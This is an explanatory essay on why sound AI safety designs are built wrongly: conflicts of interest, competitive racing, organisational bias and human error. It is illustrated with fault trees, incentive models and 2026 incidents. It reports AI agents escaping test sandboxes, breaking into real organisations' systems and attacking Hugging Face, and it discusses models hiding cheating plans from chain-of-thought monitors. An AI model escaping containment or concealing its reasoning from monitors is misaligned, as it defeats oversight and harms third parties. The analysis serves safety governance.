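# Why a known safe AI design may not be built correctly: conflicts of interest, competition, organisational bias and human error

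## What it means to build a known safe design wrongly

A safe design for an AI system is a method or rule that would make the system acceptably safe if its builders carried it out as specified. An implementation failure occurs when the design is sound but the finished system does not follow it. This can happen because the builders' pay and managers create conflicts of interest, their firms face competition, their organisations misjudge how careful they are, or the software they write contains mistakes.

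In an invented example, a company is building an AI assistant to pay its suppliers. The company writes down one safety rule, that a person must approve any payment above $1,000 before it leaves the account. The programmers and the finance department both think the rule is sensible. Six months after launch, the assistant pays a forged invoice for $40,000 that no one has looked at. The approval step works for bank transfers, but the assistant paid by card, and card payments never had the step.

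Suppose instead that the approval step covers every route, and the forger sends fifty invoices for $800 each. The assistant pays them all, as the rule allows. The company loses the same $40,000, but this time the system did what its designers specified. This is a theory failure, in which the design itself is unsound, so better programming would not have helped.

Systems engineers use validation and verification to catch these two mistakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines validation as asking "did I build the right system?" and verification as asking "did I build the system right?". Validation should have caught the $800 loophole, and verification should have caught the card route.

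The card route was also faulty for six months before any money went missing. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, use "error" for a fault like this and "failure" for the event it leads to. A system can contain such an error for years without harming anyone, so a clean record is rather weak evidence that the builders followed the design.

### Five ways for an attempt at safety to fail

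In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) include implementation failure among the events that could lead to an AI catastrophe. They model an extreme case in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains the upper hand over humanity and causes a global catastrophe. The model is a fault tree, a diagram with an unwanted outcome at the top and, layer by layer below it, the events that could bring it about.

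*A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) traces fault trees back to Bell Labs in the 1960s. Their first large-scale use was in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear plant. In a fault tree, logic gates connect each event to the events below it that can cause it. An AND gate means that all the lower events must happen for the upper one to happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

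Near the top of Barrett and Baum's tree are six conditions, all of which must hold for the catastrophe to occur. Superintelligence through self-improvement has to be possible. Somebody has to build the AI that starts the process. Containment has to fail, and so do human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. The AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. Under the condition about human attempts, Barrett and Baum list five types of failure:

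- *No attempt*: nobody tries the safety approach in question.
- *Theory failure*: the approach has a flaw in it. Their example is a philosophical mistake about goals, such as an AI that causes a catastrophe in the relentless pursuit of better chess.
- *Implementation failure*: the developers do not correctly put the technique into the actual AI, for instance because of "a coding error or a hardware glitch".
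- *Adversary failure*: someone interferes, whether a rogue member of the team, a competing project, a misguided governing body or another AI.
- *Other failure*: whatever the rest of the list leaves out.

An OR gate joins the five. Write F for the failure of the attempt and N, T, I, A and O for the five types in order. Then

F = N ∨ T ∨ I ∨ A ∨ O,

where ∨ means "or". The attempt succeeds only when F is false, and F is false only when all five letters are false. Finding a sound theory makes T false. It does nothing to the other four, and any one of them can still sink the attempt. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) draws the practical lesson from a fault tree for patient treatment: AND gates are a safety feature, because several things must go wrong together, while OR gates deserve closer investigation.

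Barrett and Baum repeat the five types of failure for each of three approaches: proving mathematically before launch that the safety measures are correct, steering the AI's goals while it improves itself, and anything else. They then split each type by whether the failure happens before or during self-improvement. This gives thirty ways for an attempt to fail, six of which are implementation failures.

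The six conditions near the top of Barrett and Baum's tree sit under AND gates, so a botched goal-safety measure leads to catastrophe only if the other five conditions also hold. Working containment, for example, would be enough to prevent it. They leave some gates undecided. One covers four kinds of measure that developers could build in before launch, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to further training. They label this gate "AND/OR?" because they do not know whether one of the four would be enough or an AI needs them all. The answer determines whether developers can get three of the measures wrong or must get all four right.

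The tree has no numbers, and its shape alone does not settle how the chances of failure combine. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also points out that this style of analysis assumes engineers can broadly list the ways of failing in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor but fits language models poorly, because they work in open-ended settings, their decision logic is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. The "other failure" branch leaves room for unforeseen failures but gives an engineer nothing specific to work on.

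### Four causes and a question for each

Barrett and Baum give two examples of implementation failure, a slip and a physical fault. The card route in the invented case could have lost its approval step in other ways, so it helps to look at what was happening among the builders.

| Cause | Question about the builders | How the card route lost its approval step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict of interest | Did they not want to do it? | A contractor on a fixed fee leaves the step out to save a week, knowing that the client never inspects the card code. |
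| Competition | Could they not afford to? | The team knows about the gap, but the fix takes three weeks and a rival launches on Monday. |
| Organisational bias | Did they wrongly believe they had done it? | The status report lists approval as complete, because bank transfers passed the test, and no manager doubts it. |
| Human error | Did they mean to and slip? | A programmer copies the transfer code to make the card code and drops a line. |

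The finished code could be identical in all four rows, so an inspector who reads only the software can tell that the system departs from the design, but not why. To find the cause, the inspector would need the contract, the launch calendar, the status reports or the programmer's recollection.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. A second programmer's review would probably catch the dropped line. It would also catch the contractor, provided the contractor does not choose the reviewer. It would not help the team with the Monday deadline, because they already know about the gap.

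Scott and Yampolskiy classify AI failures by how far people intended them: accidental (nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure), negligent (somebody could and perhaps should have foreseen it), intentional (deliberate but without malice) and malicious. This scale works better for assigning blame than for deciding what to change, because it groups together failures that need different remedies. The contractor and the hurried team both count as intentional, yet the client could fix the contractor's problem by changing the terms of payment, which would not slow down the team's rival. Similarly, most cases of organisational bias would count as negligent, and so would many slips.

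Real cases are harder to classify than the table suggests. Suppose the design calls for a two-day test before every release, and a team skips the test to meet a deadline. The cause is often competition. One way to check is to ask whether the team would have run the test if a rival had also agreed to wait two days. If no rival is involved, and the deadline was set by a manager's bonus although the company's owners would gladly have waited, the cause is a conflict of interest. The team may also have reasoned that the test had passed eleven times in a row and would surely pass again. This is a bias, because they believed the system was safe without checking, and that belief made the test seem a waste of two days. It is not a slip, because they skipped the test knowingly. This case has two causes, the deadline and the bias, and there is no good reason to choose only one.

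The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith discusses another awkward case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in which a designer thinks it likely that a system will seek power in unwanted ways and deploys it anyway. Carlsmith classifies the resulting behaviour as "unintended", but concedes that the choice is not very principled. The four questions narrow the explanation a little further. This designer holds no false belief about the system and made no slip, so they either did not want to fix the problem or lacked the means to do so.

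A case in which the designer never took up a safety method may not be an implementation failure, since it belongs under "no attempt". The sensible dividing line is whether the developer adopted a sound design. If it did, and then shipped a system that departs from that design, that is an implementation failure whatever the motive. The exception is sabotage, because Barrett and Baum already have a branch for adversaries. A contractor who leaves a gap open to help a forger belongs on that branch, but one who does so to save a week does not.

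### No complete design exists, but partial ones do

All of this supposes that somebody has a safe design to build, but for highly capable AI, nobody has a complete one that researchers agree on. Barrett and Baum wrote in 2016 that there was no clear consensus on what would make a superintelligent AI's goals safe, and little has changed in the ten years since. Casper and Mindermann judge that the current science of trustworthy AI does not adequately cover some severe risks. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes several of the most fundamental debates about AI safety as unresolved. Even a relative optimist such as Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, does not think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people, according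 to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*.

The question is whether developers would build a safe design correctly if one were known. It can be studied now because developers already have methods that deal with part of the danger, and they do not always apply them. Casper and Mindermann think that established techniques, such as monitoring and deliberate attacks by testers, could likely have prevented some recent AI incidents, and they call for research into why organisations leave safeguards out or apply too few. How developers handle these partial designs is the best evidence available on how they would handle a complete one, but it is imperfect because a company might take much more care over a rule on which everything depended.

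One partial design is the sealed sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which developers train or test a model so that its actions cannot reach other systems. The specification can be as short as "no route from inside to the open internet". If an engineer leaves a route open, that is an implementation failure. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the internet, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The design itself can also fail, even when every connection is sealed as specified. Barrett and Baum mention an AI that persuades or tricks its guards into letting it out, which a specification that covers only connections would not prevent.

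Another partial design concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The reward function may be a simple program, such as one that counts how many tests the model's code passes, or a second AI model, such as one that grades an essay. Developers package a task, the tools the model may use and the reward function together as a training environment. A large company may have many groups writing environments in parallel, and each group decides for itself what information its reward function receives.

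Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. This helps with safety because a model that is about to cheat may write down its plan, where a human or a monitoring program can read it. The rule is therefore to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. Suppose a reward function penalises any attempt whose reasoning contains a plan to cheat. Training will then favour attempts in which the model doesn't cheat, but it will equally favour those in which it cheats without writing down the plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) warns that optimising the reasoning text in this way might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

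The rule is only a partial design, and developers could follow it exactly and still lose what it protects. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if training rewards final answers for looking good, some of that pressure may carry over to the reasoning, because largely the same parts of the model produce both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a badly specified reward as a further cause. Both are theory failures of the rule. An implementation failure is much cruder, such as one group writing an environment that passes the model's whole output, including its reasoning, to the reward function. This happened in about 8% of the training episodes of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

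## Conflicts of interest between those who order, fund and build AI systems

The contractor in the invented payments example could skip the approval step and save itself a week because the client never checked. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the client, wants the work done, and the agent, here the contractor, does it.

The problem arises only if the agent's aims differ from the principal's and the agent does or knows something the principal cannot see. Economists call it hidden action when the principal cannot see what the agent does, such as how carefully a programmer tests, and hidden information when the principal cannot see what the agent knows, such as a bad test result that never reaches the client. Differing aims do little harm if nothing is hidden, and hiding does little harm if the aims are the same. A contractor who worries about forged invoices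 as much as the client does will build in the approval step even if nobody is watching, and one who cares only about the fee will do so if the client reads the code before paying.

An AI company contains a chain of such pairs. The public wants AI systems that do no serious harm. Investors fund the company, and a board oversees it for them. The board appoints a chief executive, who sets targets for team leads. The team leads give work to engineers, who hand some of it, such as building a test environment, to outside contractors. Everyone in the middle is an agent to the party above and a principal to the party below, and their aims differ. Investors collect the profits and can lose no more than they put in, so they may accept a risk to outsiders that the public would refuse. A team lead may want a promotion, and a contractor may want another contract.

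Small losses of safety effort compound along a chain of seven parties and six links. If each link passes on 95% of the safety effort that the party above wanted, about 74% reaches the bottom. At 90% per link, 53% does. These figures are too pessimistic because they are based on every party wanting less safety effort than the one above it. An engineer who cares more about safety than the chief executive does can put in more effort than the company asked for.

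The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes two agency problems in the making of very capable AI. According to John Danaher's summary of the book for IEET, a technology ethics institute, the first is between sponsors and the engineers they hire, and the second is between the engineers and the AI. Bostrom concentrates on the second, which he calls "the control problem", and treats the first as a standard problem that poses nothing too unusual. That is fair, but a standard problem can still go unsolved. Even if someone found a sound answer to the control problem, the sponsor still could not see most of what the engineers did when they built it.

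### Rewards for the work that shows

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an agent who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their opening example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such plans expected teachers to neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Teachers may also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating.

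An engineer at an AI company has a similar pair of tasks, improving capabilities and checking safety. Capability work produces features, benchmark scores and product launches. Safety checking involves reading logs and testing whether the system can escape its sandbox. A week of good checking may produce nothing to show, which makes it look the same as a week with no checking.

Some invented numbers show how the model works. Let *s* be the hours a week that an engineer spends on shipping and *c* the hours spent on checking. The engineer likes the work up to a point and then tires of it. One more hour of shipping costs the engineer 5*s* + 2.5*c* − 150 dollars, and one more hour of checking costs 5*c* + 2.5*s* − 150 dollars. A negative cost means the engineer would do the hour for its own sake. The 2.5 terms represent how time on one task makes the other more tiring.

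On top of a salary, the company pays a bonus of *b* dollars for each hour's worth of shipped work. It cannot see the checking, so it pays nothing extra for that. The engineer keeps shipping until the next hour costs as much as it earns, and keeps checking until the next hour is no longer worth doing for its own sake:

5*s* + 2.5*c* − 150 = *b*

5*c* + 2.5*s* − 150 = 0

The checking equation gives *c* = 30 − *s*/2. Putting that into the shipping equation gives *s* = 20 + *b*/3.75. Suppose also that an hour of shipping is worth $100 to the company and an hour of checking is worth $300.

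| Bonus per hour of shipping | Hours shipping | Hours checking | Total hours | Weekly value to the company, before pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | $8,000 |
| $30 | 28 | 16 | 44 | $7,600 |
| $75 | 40 | 10 | 50 | $7,000 |
| $150 | 60 | 0 | 60 | $6,000 |

Each time the bonus rises, the engineer works longer but the company gets less value. This happens even though nobody has told the engineer to stop checking, and the engineer cares as much about safety with a $150 bonus as with none, since the cost formulas are the same.

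In this example, every two extra hours of shipping remove one hour of checking, so some bonus for shipping makes sense only if an hour of checking is worth less than two hours of shipping. A real company cannot work out from the model whether that is true. A manager who sees the value of shipping every quarter, but the value of checking only once in several years, will probably underestimate the value of checking.

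With the values in the table, the best bonus is −$50, a fine for shipping. An engineer could avoid the fine by shipping less, so the best workable bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula allows for this result, even when the principal can measure the visible task perfectly.

The starkest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model assumes that the worker doesn't mind which task the hours go to. On a flat wage, such a worker follows instructions about how to divide the week. If one task earns a bonus, even a dollar, the worker spends every hour on it. They use this to explain why home-renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable. With such a bonus, the builder would finish on time but skimp on everything the owner couldn't measure.

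The company could pay for checking as well. In the example, a $75 bonus on both tasks would produce 30 hours of each. But the company needs a decent measure of checking, because with a poor one the engineer's pay varies with luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom's best bonus for a task that does not interfere with others is the value of the task divided by 1 + *rkσ*², where *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk, *k* is how fast extra effort becomes tiring, and *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the measure. If *rkσ*² is 9, the best bonus for checking worth $300 an hour is only $30. The bonus approaches zero as the noise grows without limit.

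Holmstrom and Milgrom's supporting evidence comes from other trades. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants' long-term value, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically get no performance pay. This fits the model, since a manager on commission might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that somebody else owns. But the comparison is weak evidence of how strong the effect is among AI engineers.

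### Duties that everyone shares

Companies often make safety everyone's job, which can lead to what economists call free-riding. Suppose five engineers share the duty of checking a release. An hour of checking adds $100 to a bonus they split equally, and costs the engineer who does it $60 in effort. The team would gain $40 overall, but that engineer would lose $40, because their share of the bonus is only $20. So nobody checks, even though each of them would gain $20 if a colleague did.

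When only a team's joint output is visible, no rule for sharing out the whole output can produce efficient effort. Holmstrom (1982) analysed such teams in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, and Border (2004) fills in the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on that article. Efficiency requires each member to keep working until the burden of another hour equals its value to the team. At that point, a member who skips an hour worth $100 saves about $100 of effort, so that member's pay must fall by at least that much to discourage slacking. Nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay must fall by $100, a total of $500 for a team of five. But output fell by only $100, and the rule must share out everything that remains, so total pay can fall by only $100.

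Someone outside a team can discourage its members from skipping work by withholding their pay when the team falls short. Suppose each of five engineers can do ten hours of checking, which takes effort they value at $600, and the full fifty hours are worth $5,000. The company pays each engineer $800 if the team delivers the full value and nothing otherwise. An engineer who skips an hour then saves $60 worth of effort but loses $800 in pay. Holmstrom sees this as a new role for the principal, here the company, and as an advantage for firms whose owners and workers are partly different people.

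The remedy is fragile, though. An engineer who expects a colleague to slack also expects to lose the bonus, and may as well slack too. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found that the remedy does not generally work when team members dislike risk. The company must also be able to see the team's joint output, which for safety work is largely the absence of faults. The payments assistant lacked its approval step for six months before any money disappeared, and its builders would have collected their bonuses during that time.

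Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) found in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the principal observes only the team's joint output. In the example, the engineer's share of the $100 is $50 in a team of two and $2 in a team of fifty.

A company can also name one owner for each check. Holmstrom and Milgrom find, in a model with two workers, that it is never best to make both responsible for the same task. They also find that one worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, with stronger incentives for the easily measured work. For an AI company, this suggests a separate safety team on flat pay.

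### Why the agents may do the work anyway

None of this proves that engineers neglect safety. Many people who do safety work at AI companies took the job because the technology worries them. The model allows for this, since the engineer in the table checks for 20 hours a week unpaid when the bonus is zero. Stronger motives would raise the hours of checking at every level of bonus, but the hours would still fall as the bonus rises. A company that relies on its engineers' conscience therefore still has to be careful about what else it pays for.

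Concern for reputation discourages shortcuts when other people will eventually find out about them. An engineer whose shortcut causes a public disaster will have trouble finding another job, and so will the team lead. But if a shortcut causes no visible trouble for three years, and the engineer has left by then, nobody's reputation suffers.

Another remedy, which the IEET summary calls a classic, is to pay managers in company stock. If an accident would cut the value of a $100 billion company by a tenth, and an extra week of checking would lower the chance of that accident by one in a thousand, the extra week is worth $10 million to the shareholders together. It is worth $500,000 to a chief executive with 5% of the stock, and $100 to an engineer with $1 million of stock. Stock can therefore give executives a real interest in safety while giving almost none to the employees who do the checking.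 A successful launch also raises the value of the stock. If the accident does $50 billion of damage to outsiders, the share price reflects only the part that the company has to pay for, in compensation or lost customers.

Flat pay gives the best result in the table, and salaries are already mostly flat. But if the company promotes people for launches, promotion rewards launching just as a bonus would.

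The principal can also take the competing task away. With no shipping to do, the engineer in the example would check for 30 hours a week without any bonus. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar measure. As part of a hardening effort that began in April 2026, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This is expensive, and a company can't do it for long while its rivals keep shipping.

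The remaining option is monitoring, which directly reduces how much of the agent's work is hidden. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. It is less clear how well anyone can monitor safety work, as a case from the summer of 2026 suggests.

### The evaluation environment that was not offline

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems, and outside partners build and help to run some of these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that some test environments from one partner, Irregular, were connected to the internet, although they were not supposed to be. In six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, its models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations.

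This arrangement looks like a principal-agent problem, because Irregular was working for Anthropic and Anthropic was not watching how Irregular had configured the machines. Checking every route to the internet before a run takes time, and a partner could have saved that time by skipping the check without Anthropic noticing.

The facts that Anthropic reports mostly count against the agency explanation. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection. Irregular gained nothing obvious by leaving it open and put a valuable relationship at risk. The misunderstanding would probably have happened even if Irregular had cared about the sandbox exactly as much as Anthropic did, so the open connection itself looks like an honest mistake.

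Incentives may have more to do with how long the incidents went unnoticed. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure of its own sandbox escape prompted a review. Anthropic concedes that either company could have gone through the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Each could assume that the other had checked. This resembles free-riding, but two conscientious firms would leave the same gap if they hadn't clearly divided the work. Anthropic's own security work had also missed third-party evaluations "above all", so its monitoring was weakest there.

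Anthropic does not explain in either of its two posts how it pays Irregular or who was responsible for the check. Those details would help show how much incentives contributed to the delay. The posts are also Anthropic's own account of its lapse, though a fairly self-critical one, and it was arranging an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

On 31 August Anthropic published the conditions it had asked outside partners to accept when testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model's interface. The partner verifies this before every evaluation and has the model look for ways out of the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the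 partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its permitted limits.

Other conditions concern the exercise itself. The partner confirms that the task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for other ways to succeed. The prompt sets out the permitted targets, actions and network limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, which may turn out to be false. During the run, a monitor given the scope of the exercise follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the run leaves that scope, the monitor ends it and alerts a person.

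Most of these conditions would help whether the failure came from a mistake or from someone trying to save time, so nobody has to establish the motive first. They also make someone responsible for the check. They do less to prevent hidden action, because a partner could still claim to have done a verification that it skipped, and the partner also operates the live monitor. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, and outside audits may also help.

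### Warnings that have to travel upward

An engineer who finds a gap often cannot close it alone. Someone with authority over the launch has to hear about it, and the news may have to pass through several people whose plans it upsets. The position of risk assessors within a company therefore matters, and in August 2026 it became the subject of a public dispute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. TNW added the denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing.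 The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk.

By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, this is a step in the wrong direction if those people are also responsible for launches, because each of them then has the two tasks in the table. According to OpenAI, the research leaders for these risks all report to its head of safety. If the head of safety also decides their pay and promotion, that removes much of the concern. TNW also gives the case for the new arrangement, which is that a central team's warnings can be filed without being acted on, and assessors who sit beside the engineers may learn more. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out that benefit because it assumes that how jobs are divided doesn't affect what the principal knows. OpenAI also slowed its next model in early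 August after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold, so at least one warning was acted on.

Employees also have to believe that they can deliver bad news and keep their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers then published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. They alleged that the company had used pretexts and punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

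ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives more detail on both sides' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI did not say what the three had disclosed.

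Both accounts describe an agency problem, but they differ on who the unfaithful agents were. In OpenAI's account, employees took hidden actions with information that belonged to their employer. In the researchers' account, managers punished people who were passing information to an investigator, and so to the public. An outsider cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the three disclosed, which the company regards as sensitive.

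The effect of the dismissals on colleagues depends more on why they believe the people were dismissed than on the true reason. Suppose an employee would forfeit $1 million of stock if dismissed. If the dismissals raise that employee's estimate of the risk of being dismissed for speaking up from 1% to 5%, the expected cost of giving a warning rises from $10,000 to $50,000. If the offence was real, a precise public explanation might lower the estimate again, but it could also reveal the information that OpenAI wanted to protect.

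Employees of AI companies had asked for legal protection for whistle-blowers two years earlier. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the most capable AI models, partly meets this demand. It forbids these developers to retaliate against employees who handle critical safety risks and have reasonable cause to report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass its reports to their officers and directors every quarter, so that warnings can bypass the managers in between. If an employee shows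 in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

SB 53 leaves some large gaps. It protects employees but not a contractor's staff, and it covers only reports made to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so a researcher in Korbak's position would have to find protection elsewhere.

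The Attorney General is also the closest the public has to a representative at the top of the chain, and by November 2026 that office was itself complaining that OpenAI had withheld information. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported on 16 November that the office had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. These are one party's claims in a lawsuit. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows of.

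## How competition lowers safety effort in models and experiments

Competition could lead a company to build less safety than its owners, managers and engineers all want, even if they had settled every conflict of interest among themselves. If a rival is close behind, it may launch first while the company spends a month testing the sandbox. Competitive pressure is the loss a company expects from spending that month on testing while its rivals do not. Nobody can rerun the AI industry with fewer firms to measure the effect of competition, so most research on it consists of mathematical models.

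### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, the speed at which it could build the AI without any precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' safety levels don't affect the risk of disaster once the winner is determined, because those teams never finish their AIs.

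Any team can choose *s* = 1 and remove the risk entirely, so Armstrong and colleagues in effect assume that a safe design exists and that every team knows it. Any disaster in their model happens because the winning team built less of the design than it could have, not because the theory failed.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for "enmity". A disaster gives everyone 0. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has a high *e* even if its managers like their rivals.

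Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Or it can overtake, but then it has to make up for its lower capability by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning at that level is worth about *s* − Δ. Overtaking therefore pays if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

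The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it goes up to this limit and no further:

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, a leader that chose a safety of 0.5 could lose to a runner-up that chose just under 0.2. The runner-up would then have a slightly less than 20% chance of avoiding disaster, but it would take that chance because losing would give it nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could overtake it only by dropping to zero and making disaster certain. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

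With *e* = 0.5, the same leader can keep its safety at 0.6. The runner-up gets 0.3 whether it lets the leader win or overtakes it, so it has no reason to overtake. The chance of disaster falls to 40%, although neither team has become more skilful or conscientious.

The leader wins in both cases, just as it would have if both teams had chosen total safety. With *e* = 0.5, total safety would have given the leader 1 and the runner-up 0.5, but the race gives them 0.6 and 0.3. They can't get the better outcome without an agreement, because if the leader chose *s* = 1, the runner-up would have an incentive to overtake it by choosing *s* just under 0.7. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the worse outcome gradually, with each reducing its precautions a little in response to the other.

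### Whether safety really slows a company down

In the formula *c* − *s*, every increase in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. This is a strong assumption, because some safety work saves time, such as a code review that catches a fault before it spreads. Some also helps a firm sell its product, since customers don't want an assistant that pays forged invoices. A reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, similarly argued that a team may need some safety for its AI to be effective in the real world at all.

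Suppose the model also assumes that an AI with a safety level below 0.5 works too badly to win. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the runner-up can no longer drop below 0.5 and still win, so the leader can keep its safety at 0.8, well above the minimum, instead of 0.3. A legal minimum would have the same effect if regulators could enforce it.

Customers probably don't provide such a floor for every kind of safety, though. They notice wrong answers but can't see whether the developer sealed its test sandbox, so competition can still reduce the effort spent on that work.

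Armstrong and colleagues vary how much a team gains by skimping on safety. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. If *μ* is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team could gain by dropping precautions, and the risk falls. If *μ* is close to zero, every team drops all its precautions. Saying that safety and speed hardly conflict amounts to saying that *μ* is high. That may be true of ordinary software quality, but it is harder to believe of a two-week test that delays a launch.

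Another objection is that the winner may not take everything. Several AI companies can make money at once, and a firm that expects a decent business in second place has a low *e*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a way to lower *e*, in which firms pledge to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms value the donated money as much as their own winnings, a pledge of half the prize cuts an enmity of 1 to an effective 0.5. The leader in the example can then double its safety, from 0.3 to 0.6. If they value the donations only 60% as much, its safety rises to 0.48. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm powerful enough to earn such profits might also be powerful enough to break its pledge.

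### More teams and better-informed teams

Adding teams makes a close race more likely. If the capabilities of *n* teams fall at random between 0 and *μ*, they divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the leader is ahead of the second team by *μ*/(*n* + 1) on average. With *μ* = 1, this average lead is 0.33 for two teams, 0.17 for five and 0.10 for nine. If *e* is also 1, the winner's average safety equals the average lead, and the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams, 83% for five and 90% for nine.

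Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *μ* | *e* | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
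| Five | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

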